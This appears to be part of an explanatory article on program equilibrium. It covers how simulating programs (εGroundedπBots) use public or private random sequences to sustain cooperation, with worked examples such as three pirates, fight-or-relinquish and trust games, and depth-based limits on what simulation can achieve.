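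2. The simulated rounds have the same distribution as the earlier rounds of the repeated game. A simulated program receives only the numbers from its own time step onwards, so its action can't depend on how many rounds follow.
3. Given the simulated history, the real programs choose their actions with the same joint probabilities as the strategies would in the next round.

The expected payoff in the program game is therefore the expected payoff in the last round of the repeated game. Each round the repeated game reaches is the last with probability ε, so the expected last-round payoff is ε times the expected total over all rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with ε = 0.1, permanent cooperation yields 3 per round for 10 rounds on average. The expected total is 30, and 0.1 × 30 gives the one-shot payoff of 3.

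A similar correspondence held for Oesterheld's original two-player program, but only for each player's action separately. With a public coin, the correspondence holds for the combination of actions, so it also works in games where the players need to coordinate.

### Why simulations hide private draws

When a simulated program reads its private numbers, the program running it gets only the special symbol, or marker, instead of an action.

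Showing the action instead of the marker would be misleading. Suppose players 2 and 3 each play a if their first private number is below 1/2, and b otherwise. Their real actions match half the time. Player 1's program doesn't have their private numbers, so it would have to run both programs on its own private numbers, and the simulated actions would always match. Player 2's program would use different private numbers, so it might get two b's where player 1's program got two a's, and the programs would no longer share a history. Showing the marker keeps the history the same for all of them.

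The policies in Cooper and colleagues' main proof treat a marker during normal play as a deviation. If they ignored markers, an opponent's program could read a private number, discard it and defect unseen. Once a punishment has begun, the punishers may produce markers too, but the history shows who deviated first.

The marker appears only if a program itself uses a private number, by loading it, comparing it with something or doing arithmetic with it. A program that only simulates such a program doesn't get a marker. Its actions stay visible, so the players can return to normal play after a random punishment.

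No algorithm can determine for every program whether its action depends on its private numbers. The rule therefore hides an action if the program reads the memory locations that hold those numbers, which is easy to check while the program runs. A program that never reads its private numbers can't depend on them. However, the rule also hides the actions of programs that read a private number without using it, which might seem unfair.

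Filan objects in the interview that players might reasonably feel free to use their own private randomness. Oesterheld agrees that punishing them for it isn't always necessary. Punishment may be necessary if a thief privately picks one of 20 resources at random and the others can stop the theft only by guarding the right one. But a player might want a private coin for something harmless, such as choosing a password. If the player had to use the public coin, everyone could work out the password, and only the threat of punishment would stop them from using it.

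### The folk theorem

Cooper and colleagues' folk theorem shows that correlated εGroundedπBots with a small enough common ε can form a program equilibrium that yields exactly any given payoff profile that is feasible with correlation and strictly individually rational. Tennenholtz's theorem covers only payoffs that are feasible without correlation.

The proof uses a fixed list of action combinations, one for each time step. The programs follow the list as long as the simulated history matches it. If a player deviates, the others hold that player to the minimax value from then on, using private coins if necessary.

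In fight-or-relinquish, a player who fights alone gets 10, a player who relinquishes gets 0, and both get 2 if both fight. Suppose the target payoffs are (5, 5) and ε = 0.1. If the players took turns fighting alone, starting with player 1, they would get 5.26 and 4.74, because earlier time steps are more likely. The order 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1, … gives both players exactly 5 on average. To find this order, the players work out at each time step what average payoff player 1 must get from then on for the overall average to be 5. Player 1 fights if this is at least 5, and player 2 fights otherwise. From any time step onwards, each player can still expect between 4.4 and 5.6. A player who fights out of turn gets 2 at that time step and at most 2 at later ones, so neither player gains by deviating.

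In general, let m be a player's minimax value and M the highest payoff the player can get in the base game. Suppose that, from every time step onwards, the agreement gives the player at least m + δ on average. If the player deviates, the current time step is the real one with probability ε, in which case the player gets at most M. Otherwise, the player gets at most m on average. Deviating is therefore unprofitable if ε(M − m) is at most δ.

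Strict individual rationality makes it possible to choose a δ above 0. If the agreed payoff were exactly m, this argument would fail for every ε. The proof needs a small ε for two reasons. It limits what a player can gain from a deviation that nobody sees, and it allows a fixed list to yield the exact payoffs while keeping the expected payoff from every later time step close to them. (The second part is a lemma from Fudenberg and Maskin's 1991 paper on repeated games.)

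Permanent punishment keeps the proof simple, but Cooper and colleagues note that the programs could instead punish only until the deviator is worse off than if it had not deviated. Because of the markers, the programs would have to assume the worst about any actions they couldn't see.

### Three pirates and a lawyer

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three pirates who have plundered 30 gold pieces. Each pirate can cooperate, defect by trying to run off with more than a fair share, or hire a lawyer.

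| What the pirates do | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| All cooperate | 10 each |
| One hires a lawyer, two cooperate | 9 for the one who hires, 10 for the others |
| Two or three hire a lawyer | 9 each, whatever the third does |
| One or two defect, and at most one hires a lawyer | 14 for each defector, 0 for the others |
| All defect | 14 each for pirates 1 and 2, 0 for pirate 3 |

The defectors drop the remaining gold in the sea. A pirate who hires a lawyer alone can't stop a defector, because the pirate has no money left to pay the lawyer.

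In the base game, universal cooperation isn't an equilibrium, since any pirate can get 14 instead of 10 by defecting. But any two pirates can hold the third to 9 by both hiring a lawyer, so each pirate's minimax value is at most 9. Pirate 3's is 0, because pirates 1 and 2 can both defect. The payoffs (10, 10, 10) all exceed these values, so they are strictly individually rational and the folk theorem applies.

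All three pirates can use the same policy:

```
π(history):
    if every action in the history is Cooperate:
        return Cooperate
    otherwise:
        return Lawyer
```

On time step 0 the history is empty, so the programs cooperate. They cooperate on every later time step, and each pirate gets 10. A marker counts as something other than "cooperate", so a pirate can't hide a defection by using a private coin.

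Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that first deviates on time step k. If the real time step is earlier than k, everyone cooperates and pirate 1 gets 10. If it is k, the others haven't seen the deviation, and pirate 1 can get 14. If it is later than k, both others have seen it and hire a lawyer, so pirate 1 gets 9.

The last case is (1 − ε)/ε times as likely as the second, whatever k is. The deviation therefore doesn't raise the player's average payoff if (1 − ε)/ε is at least 4, which means ε is at most 1/5. For example, a pirate who always defects gets 14ε + 9(1 − ε) = 9 + 5ε on average, which is 9.5 for ε = 0.1 and 10.25 for ε = 0.25.

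Pirate 1 could also use the public numbers to decide when to deviate. This doesn't help, because at a given time step a simulated program receives numbers with the same distribution as a real one.

The public coin matters here because two pirates must punish at the same time. If only one of them saw the defection and hired a lawyer, pirate 1 would still get 14.

### A device that simulates for everyone

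Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) obtain a similar folk theorem in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, using an outside device that simulates the whole interaction and shows all players the result before they act.

A single simulation wouldn't be enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players who have watched one know that they are in the real game, so they defect whatever they saw. The device therefore also shows the simulated players a simulation, and so on. At each level, there is a small probability, such as 1%, that the device doesn't run another simulation and the players have to act immediately. Their actions appear on the screen of the players one level up, who then act, until the real players have seen the results from every level.

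The deepest simulation is like the first round of a repeated game, and the real game is like the last. A player has a 1% probability of being in the real game, however many simulations it has watched. A player who defects is therefore 99 times as likely to be seen by players at a higher level as to profit from it.

Cooper and colleagues describe their programs, very roughly, as a decentralised version of this device. The device needs no marker for private draws, because it draws each simulated action only once and shows everyone the same result. The players also don't need to see one another's source code, but they must trust whoever runs the device.

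Kovarik and colleagues give an example in which Alice and Bob each want to donate more to a charity if the other does too. Both authorize a third party, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf, and give her programs that choose an amount after reading the amounts from earlier simulations. The programs' only input is a list of numbers, so they can't distinguish the real game from a simulation. If the programs had to make the payments through their owners' bank accounts, Cecile would need a convincing copy of the banks' systems to simulate them. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that cryptography might let the players run the simulation jointly without a third party.

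Limiting the number of simulations weakens the result. Suppose the device runs at most three simulations, each with probability 0.8 provided the previous ones ran. With probability 0.8³ = 0.512, the real players see three simulations and know that they are in the real game. This makes the interaction equivalent to a repeated game with a known last round, so cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma unravels. Some other games have cooperative equilibria even with a fixed number of rounds, and a limited device can still be useful in them.

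Like other folk theorems, this one allows unfair outcomes. For example, one player might have to accept the other's defection whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10, or face permanent defection. Kovarik and colleagues expect few such outcomes in practice because the players must agree to use the device, and they would probably agree only if they all expected to gain.

In the interview, Oesterheld is less comfortable with folk theorems because they allow many equilibria that are barely better than the worst punishment. One advantage of a public coin is that the equilibrium payoffs form a convex set, so two players who favour different equilibria can compromise on any weighted average of the two.

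### What the programs tolerate

The main advantage of simulation over code comparison is that rewriting a program doesn't matter if its behaviour stays the same. A pirate can add a space, rename a variable or use another algorithm, and the others will still cooperate. Cooper and colleagues describe this as giving the same treatment to two programs that act the same. The marker is an exception, because the others respond differently to a program that reads a private number and ignores it than to one that never reads it, even though the two act the same.

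The players still have to agree on how to use the public sequence, and a mismatch does more harm under some agreements than others. If the pirates choose different values of ε, their programs still cooperate, because "cooperate" is the agreed action on every time step. But the programs may simulate different numbers of rounds, so one may detect a deviation that another misses. In fight-or-relinquish, different values of ε could disrupt play even when no one deviates, because the programs could be on different time steps and reach different answers about whose turn it is to fight.

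### What the coin's source has to guarantee

Oesterheld suggests imagining a central party that generates the sequence and gives it to all the programs. This party has to keep the sequence secret until the players have submitted their programs. If pirate 1 learns in advance that the real time step will be 7, pirate 1 can submit a program that defects only on that step. The other programs simulate time steps 0 to 6, detect only cooperation and therefore cooperate, so pirate 1 gets 14.

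The programs also must not be able to look up the original sequence. If that sequence were on a public website, a program with internet access could compare it with the one it received. Missing numbers at the start would reveal a simulation, so the program could cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real game. This can't happen in Cooper and colleagues' model, because a program's only information is its input, and a shortened random sequence looks like a complete one.

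Players who don't trust a central party can combine random seeds from their own programs, but a finite seed brings back a last time step.

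## What is lost when simulating programs have only private coins?

Without a public coin, each program has only its own private random sequence. The εGroundedπBots of Cooper and colleagues still halt, but each real program simulates a different repeated game. Filan finds private coins more realistic than a public one because they let a player sample what the opponent might do without learning what it will do.

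With only private coins, the real programs act on independent random numbers, so the players lose the payoffs that require correlation. In fight-or-relinquish, they can no longer arrange for exactly one of them to relinquish each time, and the best equal payoff they could hope for falls from 5 to 3.125.

The other loss concerns punishment, and it can rule out even agreements that involve no randomness, such as universal cooperation among the three pirates.

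### A defection that depends on one unused number

Suppose all three pirates have agreed to cooperate and use ε = 0.1. Pirate 1 considers submitting a different program, which finds the first number in its sequence below 0.1, the stopping point, and reads the next number. If that next number is below q, the program defects. Otherwise it does what the agreed program would do.

The agreed programs never use the number after the stopping point. They only remove numbers from the front of a sequence, and they never remove the stopping point. Suppose pirate 2's sequence starts with 0.52, 0.31, 0.84, 0.07, 0.66. Pirate 2's program simulates three rounds, and in each round pirate 1's program receives a sequence in which 0.66 follows 0.07. If q = 0.75, the simulated pirate 1 defects in all three rounds. If 0.91 followed 0.07 instead, the simulated pirate 1 would cooperate in all three.

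Simulating more rounds therefore doesn't help pirate 2. If pirate 1's program defected 10% of the time and made a fresh draw on every time step, pirate 2's program would catch at least one defection 47% of the time. When everything depends on the unused number, it catches one only 9% of the time. In general, the chance is (1 − ε)q, which is always less than q. (If the players use different values of ε, pirate 1's program can look for the first number below the smallest one.)

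The three real programs also have three different sequences. Whether pirate 1 really defects, whether pirate 2 detects a defection and whether pirate 3 does are independent events. For example, the pirates might have these numbers after their stopping points:

| Whose sequence | Number after the stopping point | Result if q = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Pirate 1 | 0.66 | Pirate 1 defects |
| Pirate 2 | 0.91 | Pirate 2 detects nothing and cooperates |
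| Pirate 3 | 0.20 | Pirate 3 detects a defection and hires a lawyer |

This assumes that pirate 3's program is not on time step 0, when it would simulate nothing. A single lawyer can't stop a defector, so pirate 1 gets 14. If pirate 3's program simulates more than one round, pirate 2 also hires a lawyer in the later simulated rounds, and the punishment works in that simulation. But the real pirate 2 has run a different simulation. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld calls these simulated exchanges "complete fiction" when the players have no shared randomness.

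Filan wonders whether the players would also have trouble telling a punisher from a deviator. Oesterheld doubts it, because everyone within one simulation uses the same random numbers. The simulated history therefore still shows that pirate 1 defected first and that pirate 2 was only responding. The programs can identify whom to punish even though they can't coordinate on when to do it.

### Why the pirates can no longer cooperate

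Cooper and colleagues show that pirate 1 profits from this deviation with q = 3/4, whatever the others do in response. The calculation uses 3/4 as the chance of detection, but the true chance is slightly lower, which can only help pirate 1.

Suppose first that pirates 2 and 3 each hire a lawyer when they detect a defection. Both do so with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, and everyone then gets 9. With probability 7/16, at most one of them hires a lawyer, which doesn't affect pirate 1. Pirate 1 then gets 14 for defecting or 10 for cooperating, which averages 3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 10 = 13. The expected payoff is

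9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 172/16 = 10.75.

Now suppose that pirates 2 and 3 respond by defecting. This does nothing to a pirate 1 who really defects, since pirate 1 gets 14 even if all three defect. It only hurts pirate 1 when pirate 1 cooperates, which happens with probability 1/4. Pirate 1 then gets 10 if neither of the others defects, which has probability 1/16, and 0 otherwise. The expected payoff is

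3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 1/16 × 10 = 10 21/32, or about 10.66.

Both payoffs are above the 10 that pirate 1 gets by cooperating. Combining the two punishments doesn't help. If pirate 2 responds by defecting and pirate 3 by hiring a lawyer, the lone lawyer is useless and pirate 1 gets 11.125. Cooper and colleagues prove that no mixture of the two responses works better than the more effective pure response.

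The choice of q matters, because the two punishments have opposite weaknesses.

| q | Pirate 1's payoff if the others hire lawyers | Pirate 1's payoff if the others defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.39 | 8.69 |
| 0.5 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| 0.75 | 10.75 | 10.66 |
| 0.9 | 9.87 | 12.61 |
| 1 | 9 | 14 |

Lawyers deter frequent defection, but they rarely coincide when defection is rare. Defecting in response deters rare defection, because it usually hits pirate 1 while pirate 1 is cooperating. For q between about 0.69 and 0.88, neither deters defection. The other pirates could not deter it even if they knew in advance that pirate 1 had chosen q = 3/4.

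With a public coin, the same trick would fail. The number after the stopping point would be the same for everyone, so the other two pirates would both hire lawyers exactly when pirate 1 defects. For very small ε, pirate 1 would then get 1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × 9 = 9.25. If the other two hired lawyers together but independently of the real defection, pirate 1 would get 10. When all three events are independent, pirate 1 gets 10.75. Half of the 1.5 difference therefore comes from the other two hiring lawyers independently of each other, and half from their doing so independently of the real defection.

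### A schedule in place of a coin flip

Private coins still allow many agreements, including some in which a player randomizes. The old problem remains that a single sample isn't enough to check whether a program follows the agreed odds. Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem by making every simulated action predictable.

Each player follows a fixed list of actions, one for each time step. The only randomness is in which time step turns out to be the real one. With ε = 0.1, for example, a player who plays one action on even time steps and another on odd ones plays the first action 52.6% of the time. An opponent who knows the whole list knows exactly which action to expect at any time step it simulates, but it doesn't know the real action, because the real time step depends on a private sequence.

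Cooper and colleagues prove that such a list exists for every mixed strategy if ε is small enough. The whole list reproduces the intended probabilities exactly, and the part remaining from any time step onwards reproduces them closely. Otherwise, a player might gain by following the list up to a favourable point and then deviating. The result follows from the same lemma by Fudenberg and Maskin that gave the list of action combinations for the public coin. Here each player has a separate list, and the real time steps are independent, so the players' actions are independent.

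The trust game shows how this works. If player 1 sends the $3, the payoffs are 2 and 4 when player 2 is greedy, and 4 and 2 when player 2 is charitable. Cooper and colleagues give the players these policies:

- Player 2 is charitable on even time steps and greedy on odd ones.
- Player 1 sends the money, unless the last simulated round was an even time step and player 2 was greedy in it.

With ε = 0.1, player 1 always sends the money and player 2 is charitable 52.6% of the time. The expected payoffs are 3.05 for player 1 and 2.95 for player 2. Player 1 can't gain by deviating, because keeping the money yields only 3 and player 2's policy doesn't depend on what player 1 does.

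Suppose player 2 submits a program that is sometimes greedy on even time steps, which raises its overall probability of being greedy by d. For any even time step, the chance that player 1's program is on the next one is 0.9 times the chance that player 2's real program is on that one. Player 1 therefore keeps the money with probability 0.9d. Player 2's real time step is independent of this, so its expected payoff is

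(1 − 0.9d)(2.95 + 2d).

A small increase in d raises the second factor by 2 per unit, but the greater risk of getting nothing lowers the payoff by 0.9 × 2.95, or about 2.65, per unit, so the payoff falls as d rises. A player 2 who is always greedy has d = 0.526 and gets only 2.11. The same argument works for any ε below about 0.29.

Oesterheld's earlier two-player program can't enforce this agreement because it can't determine which time step a simulated action came from. Like that program, Player 1's policy in the example uses nothing from before the previous round, so the difference comes from having access to the time step.

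Relying on a schedule makes the arrangement less robust, because the players must agree on the schedule itself as well as the odds. Player 2 can't replace it with its own coin flips, even at the same odds. If player 2's program chose independently at each time step, with a 52.6% chance of being charitable, player 1's program would often find it greedy on an even time step. As a result, player 1's program would keep the money 22% of the time, and player 2's payoff would fall to about 2.29.

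### Which payoffs private coins can sustain

Cooper and colleagues generalize the pirates' problem into a condition on payoffs. Suppose the players have agreed on mixed strategies s₁, …, sₙ, which give player i an expected payoff of vᵢ. Three further choices describe a deviation by player i and the others' responses:

- Player i switches to another strategy d with probability q.
- Every other player j has a response Rⱼ(a) for each action a that it might detect player i playing.
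- Rⱼ(d) is the resulting mixture of responses when player i's action comes from d.

For very small ε, each of the others responds with probability q, independently of the rest and of player i's real action. Player i's expected payoff is then

Uᵢ(q, d, R) = uᵢ((1 − q)sᵢ + q·d, and (1 − q)sⱼ + q·Rⱼ(d) for every other player j).

In any equilibrium of uncorrelated εGroundedπBots, the payoffs must be feasible without correlation and, for every player i,

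vᵢ ≥ min over R of max over q and d of Uᵢ(q, d, R).

In words, the others must have a plan of responses that makes every such deviation unprofitable, even though player i can choose q and d to suit the plan. At q = 1, this requires only that player i get at least the minimax value. Smaller values of q add the further restriction, as with the pirates.

The sufficient condition is almost the same. The payoffs are attainable if they are feasible without correlation and, for some λ above 0 and every player i,

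vᵢ ≥ min over R of max over q and d of [Uᵢ(q, d, R) + λq].

The deviation must now lose at least λ per unit of probability, though λ can be arbitrarily small. (The published condition subtracts λq, but its proof requires adding it.) This margin covers two errors that shrink with ε. The first arises because the others detect nothing on time step 0, and the second because a fixed list only approximates the intended odds from a later time step onwards.

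Fight-or-relinquish shows how narrow the gap between the two conditions is. Suppose each player relinquishes with probability 3/8, which gives each an expected payoff of 3.125. If player 1 switches to always fighting with probability q and player 2 responds by fighting, player 1's expected payoff is 3.125 − 1.125q². Player 1 loses by deviating, so the agreement meets the necessary condition. But for any λ > 0, the loss is smaller than λq when q is small enough, so the agreement fails the sufficient condition. If the players relinquish with probability 0.35 instead, they get 3.12 each, and the same deviation gives player 1 3.12 − 0.14q − 0.98q². This meets the sufficient condition with λ = 0.14. The two results leave open whether private coins can sustain exactly 3.125 for each player, but they guarantee that private coins can sustain equal payoffs arbitrarily close to it.

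### A test with small deviations

Checking every q and every plan of responses can be laborious. For small q there is a shortcut, because the chance that two players depart from the agreement at once is roughly q² and hardly matters. It is then enough to add up the effects of each player departing alone. The payoffs are unattainable if some strategy d for player i satisfies

[uᵢ(d, s₋ᵢ) − vᵢ] + Σⱼ min over s′ⱼ of [uᵢ(s′ⱼ, s₋ⱼ) − vᵢ] > 0,

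where the sum runs over the other players and s₋ⱼ means that everyone except j keeps to the agreement. The first bracket is what player i gains by deviating if nobody responds. Each term in the sum is the worst that player j can do to player i while everyone else, including player i, behaves as agreed. (The published formula subtracts vᵢ only once, but Cooper and colleagues subtract it for every player when they apply the test.)

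Punishments that require two players at once do not help sustain cooperation here. Suppose the pirates could punish only by hiring lawyers. Pirate 1 gains 4 by defecting alone, and neither of the others can hurt pirate 1 by hiring a lawyer alone. These changes in pirate 1's payoff add up to 4 + 0 + 0 = 4, so cooperation would be impossible.

In the actual game, pirates 2 and 3 can also defect, and either defection can reduce pirate 1's payoff by the full 10. The total is 4 − 10 − 10 = −16, so the game passes the test even though cooperation fails at q = 3/4. Oesterheld says in the interview that low-probability deviations are usually more troublesome, but the pirates are an exception.

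### When correlation makes no difference

There is a class of games in which private coins are as good as a public one. Payoffs are additively separable if each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on one player's action:

uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) = uᵢ₁(a₁) + … + uᵢₙ(aₙ).

The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is an example, but the pirates' game is not, because the effect of hiring a lawyer there depends on whether someone else hires one too.

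The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the terms are correlated. In a separable game, a player's expected payoff therefore depends only on how often each player takes each action, not on whether the players' actions are correlated.

Private coins leave these frequencies unchanged. Each program simulates the others on its own random sequence, so its action has the same distribution whether or not the other real programs share that sequence. Even in the pirates' game, each of the other players hires a lawyer equally often with private or public coins, and the only difference is how often they do so at the same time. In a separable game, the payoffs are therefore ε times those of a repeated game, as with a public coin.

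From this, Cooper and colleagues derive a folk theorem. If payoffs are additively separable, uncorrelated εGroundedπBots with a small enough common ε can sustain every payoff profile that is feasible without correlation and strictly individually rational. Correlation wouldn't make any other payoffs feasible in such a game, so the players lose nothing by having only private coins.

The general condition gives another way to see this. Let mᵢ be player i's minimax value. In a separable game, each player's switch has the same effect on player i's payoff whatever the others do. If player i deviates with probability q and the others respond with their harshest punishment equally often, player i gets at most

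(1 − q)vᵢ + q·mᵢ.

This payoff falls linearly as q rises, so a deviation that doesn't help the player at q = 1 doesn't help at any smaller q either. The loss is at least vᵢ − mᵢ per unit of probability, which gives the margin λ. In the pirates' game, the payoff against lawyers is also 10 at q = 0 and 9 at q = 1, but it rises above 11 in between.

The theorem covers the lopsided agreement in the Prisoner's Dilemma in which player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time. Player 2 can follow a list of time steps on which to cooperate, and player 1's program defects if it detects that player 2 has departed from it.

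It also covers the transfer game, in which player 2 gains 5 by defecting and players 1 and 3 can each take 3 from player 2 in response. The earlier result that cooperation is stable for ε below 1/6 also holds with private coins, because it depends only on how often each player detects a defection.

The punishers in this game are as uncoordinated as the pirates, but this doesn't weaken their punishment on average. Take q = 1/2 and a very small ε. With a public coin, players 1 and 3 punish together half the time, and player 2 loses 1/2 × 6 = 3 on average. With private coins, both punish a quarter of the time and exactly one does half the time, so player 2 loses 1/4 × 6 + 1/2 × 3 = 3 on average. Either way, the loss exceeds the 2.5 that player 2 gains by defecting.

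## Can a better simulating program make up for the missing public coin?

With private coins, the pirates can't sustain cooperation if they use εGroundedπBots. But these programs all choose their time steps in the same way, and they get only one action per opponent in each simulated round. A program that takes more samples, or divides the simulation work differently, might do better. Cooper and colleagues therefore ask what any program can achieve by running the others.

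### Simulationist programs

A simulationist program uses the other players' programs only by running them and never inspects their text. It can run them any number of times and on any random sequence. For each run, it must also supply the source code of the simulated program's opponents, and these opponents must be either the players' actual programs or other simulationist programs.

The definition is recursive and starts from programs that ignore their opponents, such as "always defect". εGroundedπBots are simulationist, but the copy-checking program is not.

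Without the restriction on opponents, a program could detect differences in another program's text indirectly. Suppose player 2 submits εGroundedFairBot, and player 1's program runs it against an invented opponent that cooperates if the text it reads matches one particular version of εGroundedFairBot and defects otherwise. With probability 1 − ε, player 2's program runs this invented opponent on its own text and copies the result; otherwise it cooperates. It therefore always cooperates if its text matches, but cooperates only with probability ε if the text contains an extra space. Player 1's program can then base its action on that space without reading player 2's text directly.

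With three players, the leak can pass through player 2's program to reveal player 3's text:

1. Player 1's program runs player 2's program and supplies two opponents, an invented program and player 3's real one.
2. Player 2's program runs the first of these opponents, giving it the text of player 3's program and of some fixed program.
3. The invented program compares the two texts, and its action shows whether they are identical.
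4. Player 2's program copies that action, which player 1's program then sees.

Player 1's program could then treat two versions of player 3's program differently even if they behaved identically on every input.

In the interview, Filan points out a problem with defining robustness by behaviour alone. Two copy-checking programs that word the same rule differently also behave differently, because each compares its opponent's text with its own. If robustness only required a program to treat opponents with the same behaviour alike, it could still treat these two differently. Filan suggests instead building up a recursive definition from a simple program, roughly as the definition of simulationist programs does.

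### Two samples instead of one

More samples help in a harsher version of the trust game. Player 1 again either keeps $3 or sends it to player 2, doubled to $6. Player 2 now either returns $4 (fair) or keeps all $6 (greedy).

| | Player 2 is greedy | Player 2 is fair |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Player 1 sends** | 0, 6 | 4, 2 |

Both players would like an agreement in which player 1 sends the money and player 2 is fair, but εGroundedπBots can't sustain it with private coins. Player 2 gains 4 by being greedy, and player 1 can take away only the 2 that player 2 gets under the agreement, so the agreement fails the test for small deviations.

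Suppose player 2's program is greedy with probability g. If player 1 sends the money, player 2 gets 6g + 2(1 − g) = 2 + 4g on average. If player 1's program takes one sample and sends the money only if the sample is fair, player 2's expected payoff is

(1 − g)(2 + 4g).

This is highest at g = 1/4, where player 2 gets 2.25 instead of 2. If player 1's program takes two independent samples and sends the money only if both are fair, player 2's expected payoff is

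(1 − g)²(2 + 4g) = 2 − 6g² + 4g³,

which is never above 2 for any probability g.

| Probability of greed | Player 2's payoff with one sample | Player 2's payoff with two samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.16 | 1.94 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The agreement is therefore an equilibrium if player 2's program always outputs "fair" and player 1's program checks it twice. Player 1 has no reason to deviate either, because sending yields 4 and keeping yields 3.

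In general, player 1 needs at least as many samples as the ratio of player 2's gain from greed to player 2's payoff from fairness. Here the ratio is 4/2 = 2. If a greedy player 2 could keep $20 instead of $6, the ratio would be 18/2 = 9, so player 1 would need at least nine samples.

The samples have to be independent. An εGroundedπBot may simulate many rounds, but an opponent can make its own behaviour in all of them depend on the same unused random number. Player 1's program avoids this by running player 2's program once on the odd-numbered entries of its random sequence and once on the even-numbered entries, so the two runs share no random numbers.

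Repeated sampling usually creates a risk that the programs never halt, because the runs can multiply faster than the coin flips stop them. This can't happen in the trust game, because player 2's program never runs anything. Oesterheld says in the interview that if only one player needs to simulate, that player's program could run 10,000 simulations. But this works only in games where the other player doesn't need to check anything.

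When several players have to watch one another, a program can still take multiple samples safely if every sample comes from a time step earlier than its own. The programs can also use different distributions over time steps. In the trust game, for example, player 2's program always acts immediately, while player 1's always simulates one level.

### Depth as a time step

Even with these improvements, what simulation can achieve is limited. Cooper and colleagues prove this by assigning a time step to every simulationist program, even if its author didn't intend one.

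The time step is the depth of the program's simulation tree when it runs against the agreed opponents. A program that runs nothing has depth 0, one that runs only programs of depth 0 has depth 1, and so on. The depth may depend on the program's random sequence.

Suppose player 1 submits a program that first runs the agreed program and counts its depth. The new program outputs the agreed action if the depth is less than 4 and deviates otherwise.

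When player 2's program runs on a random sequence that gives it depth 4, every program inside its simulation has a depth of at most 3. At those depths, player 1's new program acts exactly like the agreed one. A copy-checker would still detect the deviation because the program's text is different, but player 2's simulationist program can detect it only if its own depth is at least 5.

The same reasoning applies at any depth t. Let Tᵢ be the depth of player i's program. If player i deviates whenever Tᵢ is at least t, player j can respond only when Tⱼ is at least t + 1. The programs have separate private coins, so their depths are independent.

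For an agreement in which each player i always plays a fixed action cᵢ, this gives a necessary condition. Let p be the probability that Tᵢ ≥ t, and qⱼ the probability that Tⱼ ≥ t + 1. For every t and every alternative strategy d, the agreed payoff must satisfy

vᵢ ≥ min over s of uᵢ((1 − p)cᵢ + p·d, and (1 − qⱼ)cⱼ + qⱼ·sⱼ for every other player j).

Here sⱼ is player j's response, which may depend on t and d. If the condition fails, player i can profit from some deviation whatever the others do. The full theorem also covers agreed strategies that vary with depth.

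The condition allows the punishers to respond as if they knew the deviator's exact odds at every earlier depth, which is more than they could learn from any finite number of samples. So if an agreement fails the condition, more sampling can't fix it.

### The assumption about halting

The theorem assumes that whether each program halts doesn't depend on what the others output. More precisely, the programs must halt against each other with probability 1, and must still do so whenever one player switches to a program that halts on every input on which the original halts.

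This assumption rules out looping forever as a tactic. Without it, a pirate could submit a program that loops whenever it detects a defection. Any defection it might detect would then leave the payoffs undefined and so not count as an improvement, which would make universal cooperation an equilibrium on a technicality.

εGroundedπBots satisfy the assumption. It also guarantees that a player can switch to a fixed minimax strategy without stopping the other programs from halting, so every equilibrium must be individually rational.

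### Why the pirates still can't cooperate

In the pirates' game, everyone gets 10 by cooperating, a successful defector gets 14, and two lawyers together limit everyone to 9. Cooper and colleagues use the depth condition to show that no simulationist programs with only private coins can sustain universal cooperation.

Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability a, where a is at least 3/4. If the others respond by defecting, pirate 1 still gets 14 whenever it really defects. That alone gives an average of at least 3/4 × 14 = 10.5, so this response can't deter pirate 1. Mixing the two punishments is no better than using the more effective one, so the others have to hire lawyers.

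Assume, to make deterrence as easy as possible, that pirate 3 always detects the deviation and hires a lawyer. Pirate 2 detects it with probability b. Compared with cooperating, pirate 1 gains 4 if it defects and pirate 2 hires no lawyer, and loses 1 if pirate 2 does hire one. The deviation is unprofitable only if

4a(1 − b) ≤ b, which means b ≥ 4a/(4a + 1).

When a is at least 3/4, b must also be at least 3/4. Pirate 2 can detect the deviation only at a greater depth than where the deviation starts, so pirate 2's program must reach that greater depth with probability at least 3/4.

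Pirate 2 can take advantage of this by defecting only at that depth or deeper. To deter pirate 2, pirate 1's program must reach an even greater depth with probability at least 3/4, and so on.

| Deviation | Minimum chance that the deviator reaches this depth | Minimum chance that the other pirate detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Pirate 1 defects at every depth | 1 | 0.8 |
| Pirate 2 defects at depth 1 or more | 0.8 | 0.762 |
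| Pirate 1 defects at depth 2 or more | 0.762 | 0.753 |
| Pirate 2 defects at depth 3 or more | 0.753 | 0.751 |

The required probabilities approach 3/4 but never fall below it. A program that halts with probability 1 can't meet them, because the chance that its simulation reaches depth t must fall to zero as t grows. Cooper and colleagues phrase this as a contradiction. If t is the last depth that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4, deterrence requires the program to reach depth t + 2 with at least that probability.

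The payoffs (10, 10, 10) are feasible without correlation and strictly individually rational, so Tennenholtz's folk theorem covers them. Simulationist programs with only private coins therefore can't sustain every payoff profile that the theorem covers.

Programs that compare code can sustain these payoffs without any coins. All three pirates submit the same program, which cooperates if the three texts match and hires a lawyer otherwise. A pirate who submits a different text then always faces two lawyers and gets 9. The mismatch coordinates the other two programs much as a public coin would, because both detect it in the same game.

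### Why two players may do better

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs that halt can meet the same chain of requirements, because the requirements shrink towards zero. The first player gains p by defecting with probability p, and loses 3 if the second player responds by defecting. A detection probability of p/3 is therefore enough to deter the first player. To deter the second player from defecting with probability p/3, the first needs a detection probability of only p/9, and so on.

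Cooper and colleagues prove that something similar holds for a large class of agreements between two players. The agreement must be strictly individually rational and strictly Pareto optimal, meaning that any other pair of strategies leaves at least one player worse off. The second property must also hold for small deviations. If we add up the effects of each player departing from the agreement alone, at least one player must lose overall. (The published inequality is correct only if payoffs are shifted so that the agreement gives each player 0, as the proof does.)

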